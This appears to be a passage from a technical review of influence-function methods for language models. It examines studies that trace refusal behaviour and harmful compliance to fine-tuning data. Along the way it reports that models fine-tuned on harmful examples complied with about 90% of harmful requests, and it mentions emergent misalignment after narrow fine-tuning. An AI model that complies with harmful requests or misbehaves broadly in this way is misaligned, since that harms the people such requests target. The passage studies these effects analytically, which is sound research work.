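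Much of that effect came from the new text rather than the choice of examples. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as compliance lowered the score on WildJailbreak, another set of harmful requests, from 0.792 to 0.334. Rewriting random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346.

Rewriting also differs from the change that the original score describes, as the paper acknowledges. Its first-order effect is the new response's score minus the old one's, as with replacing a whole document, whereas deletion involves only the old response, which the model may already predict well. An unexpected refusal has a large gradient, and probably a large positive score too if it resembles the target refusals. As a check, the paper reports the new responses' scores under the original model. They were much higher than the old responses' scores, and for the lowest-scoring examples they changed from negative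 to positive.

This explains why examples from both ends of the ranking were good targets for rewriting. It also suggests that the signs of the original scores may have had some use. If the new refusals had similar scores whichever responses they replaced, replacing the lowest-scoring responses should increase abstention most, because it also removes a negative influence. It did so in three of the four models.

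The failure of deleting and doubling could come from the scores, the intervention or the test:

- The scores used EK-FAC on the MLP layers only, and they describe the end of a single pass through the data, when training was unlikely to have converged.
- The models had already learned a lot in pretraining, and 62,400 other fine-tuning examples remained after each deletion, so the true effect may have been small.
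- The scores predicted the log-probability of 300 specific sets of words, but the paper reports how often a judge counted a model's own response as a refusal.

Comparing the predicted and actual changes in the log-probability of those 300 refusals would help distinguish these explanations. The two models from the same family shared 41.5% of their highest-scoring examples, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance, so the rankings aren't just noise. But both models could have the same systematic error.

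Dai and colleagues also removed 2.5% of the training examples, so the size of the removed share doesn't explain why their selection had a clear effect and this one didn't. Their models learned all their grammar from the corpus, over 14 to 17 passes, and they measured success on sentences from the same templates as the queries. Both differences make removing data more likely to have a visible effect.

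### Three proposed causes of failure

Li and colleagues propose three reasons for their poor results. The first is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost the same as $1/\lambda$ times the identity matrix, which would reduce an influence score to a rescaled dot product of gradients. They argue that this happens when the loss curves in far fewer directions than the model has parameters, and illustrate it with random matrices. This would explain why LiSSA and the plain dot product gave nearly the same results in their experiments.

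The argument has a gap because the inverse is $1/\lambda$ only in the flat directions, and with a Gauss-Newton Hessian, a training document's gradient has no component in the completely flat ones. In the curved directions, the approximation can be very poor. With a curvature of 1 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the correct factor is 0.99, while $1/\lambda$ is 100. The argument's error formula, the size of the Hessian divided by $\lambda^2$, is accurate only if every curvature is far below $\lambda$. The similar results could instead mean that the damping was too strong or that LiSSA stopped too early, since either would bring the scores close to a dot product.

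Their second reason is that nobody can tell whether fine-tuning has converged. They found that the accuracy of influence methods fluctuated during training, while RepSim's stayed high. The PBRF doesn't require convergence, but its slope still depends on where training stopped, so scores from different checkpoints can differ.

The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on benign examples and fine-tuning it on harmful ones moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but its compliance with harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points in one case and 90.71 in the other.

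This objection applies to measuring influence by how far the parameters move. The formula instead multiplies the move by the query's gradient, which keeps only the part that affects the query. The distance between the benign and harmful models was 0.18, about what one would expect from two moves of 0.13 at right angles. By the same calculation, the moves that produced the harmful model and the model trained on the mixture were also almost at right angles, although both models complied with about 90% of harmful requests. Only a small part of each move can therefore have mattered for safety, and the query's gradient is supposed to isolate that part.

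A narrower version of the third objection is more convincing, since the log-probability of one reply is a poor measure of a tendency such as refusing. Quirke and colleagues offer a way around this, in which a researcher samples several replies to a prompt, has another language model rate how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and weights the replies' gradients by these ratings. They report that an earlier study used this method to trace emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. Removing the training data it identified reduced the misbehaviour about as much as filtering with a leading harmful-content classifier, and sometimes more.

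### The size of the effect

None of the removal experiments above can check the predicted change in nats, because Sindlinger and colleagues used cosines, Dai and colleagues rescaled their scores, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* measured refusal rates.

Quirke and colleagues retrained 400 GPT-2 models and reported Pearson correlations as well as rank correlations, so their results give some information about the size of effects. The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variation that the predictions would explain after the best possible rescaling. Averaged over 50 queries, the correlation was 0.295 for EK-FAC and 0.431 for SOURCE, which gives shares of roughly 9% and 19%. For MAGIC, whose predictions Ilyas and Engstrom had already found to be the right size, the share was about 96%. Rescaling EK-FAC's scores therefore could not make them accurate predictions for these runs.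 Some of the gap comes from effects specific to one run, which EK-FAC isn't designed to estimate.

Quirke and colleagues describe their methods as approximating the effect of leaving out a single example, but this test leaves out many examples at a time and adds up their scores, which can hide the effect of any one example. EleutherAI's *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k* is a separate collection of retrained models for the same kind of test. It contains 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained without a random 1% of about 8,000 chunks of text, so each model reflects the combined effect of removing roughly 80 chunks of 512 tokens.

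If the draws were independent, each chunk would be missing from one model on average, and about 37% of chunks would be missing from none. The scores of chunks that are never missing add the same amount to every prediction, so they could take any values without changing the correlation. The other scores affect the correlation only through sums over 80 chunks. A collection like this can measure how well a method predicts the effects of small random removals, but it can't confirm the score of a particular document.

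In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) trained Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on one sentence at a time and measured how its average loss per token changed on other sentences. They used made-up words, as in "a klarbu is a pimjon", so that the model could not already know the facts, and averaged the results over ten sets of words.

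The effects depended more on shared words than on meaning. After training on "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev", the model was hardly more likely to produce "a klarbu has a greev", and the probability of the opposite statement changed about as little. Putting the same sentences in the prompt worked much better. Training on a sentence also slightly changed the loss on an unrelated sentence about frogs hibernating.

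Matelsky and colleagues conclude that models like Phi-3 can't generalise or reason as they appear to. That conclusion is too strong, because training very briefly on one sentence is a poor way to teach a new concept. The experiment also matches the counterfactual behind a gradient dot product more closely than the one behind an influence score.

One result from Matelsky and colleagues does bear on the formula. If the measured quantity is the log-probability of a whole sentence, the score of sentence A for sentence B must equal the score of B for A, because the inverse Hessian is symmetric. They found roughly this symmetry in a small image classifier, but in Phi-3 the effect of A on B generally differed from the effect of B on A. The optimiser may explain the difference, because Adam and similar optimisers rescale each parameter's update, which can break the symmetry even when the tangent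 line is accurate. If the optimiser is not the reason, the difference would be an error that a better estimate of the curvature could not fix.

They did not calculate influence scores for their sentences, so the experiment can't show how well the scores predict the size of these effects. Chang and colleagues came closer by taking single training steps on highly ranked sentences, but they compared average gains between methods rather than each sentence's gain with its score. Testing the claim that one more copy adds $s$ nats would require calculating scores and measuring gains for the same documents, including many with low scores. Short warm-started runs with a matching control run would keep the noise between full training runs from hiding the effect.
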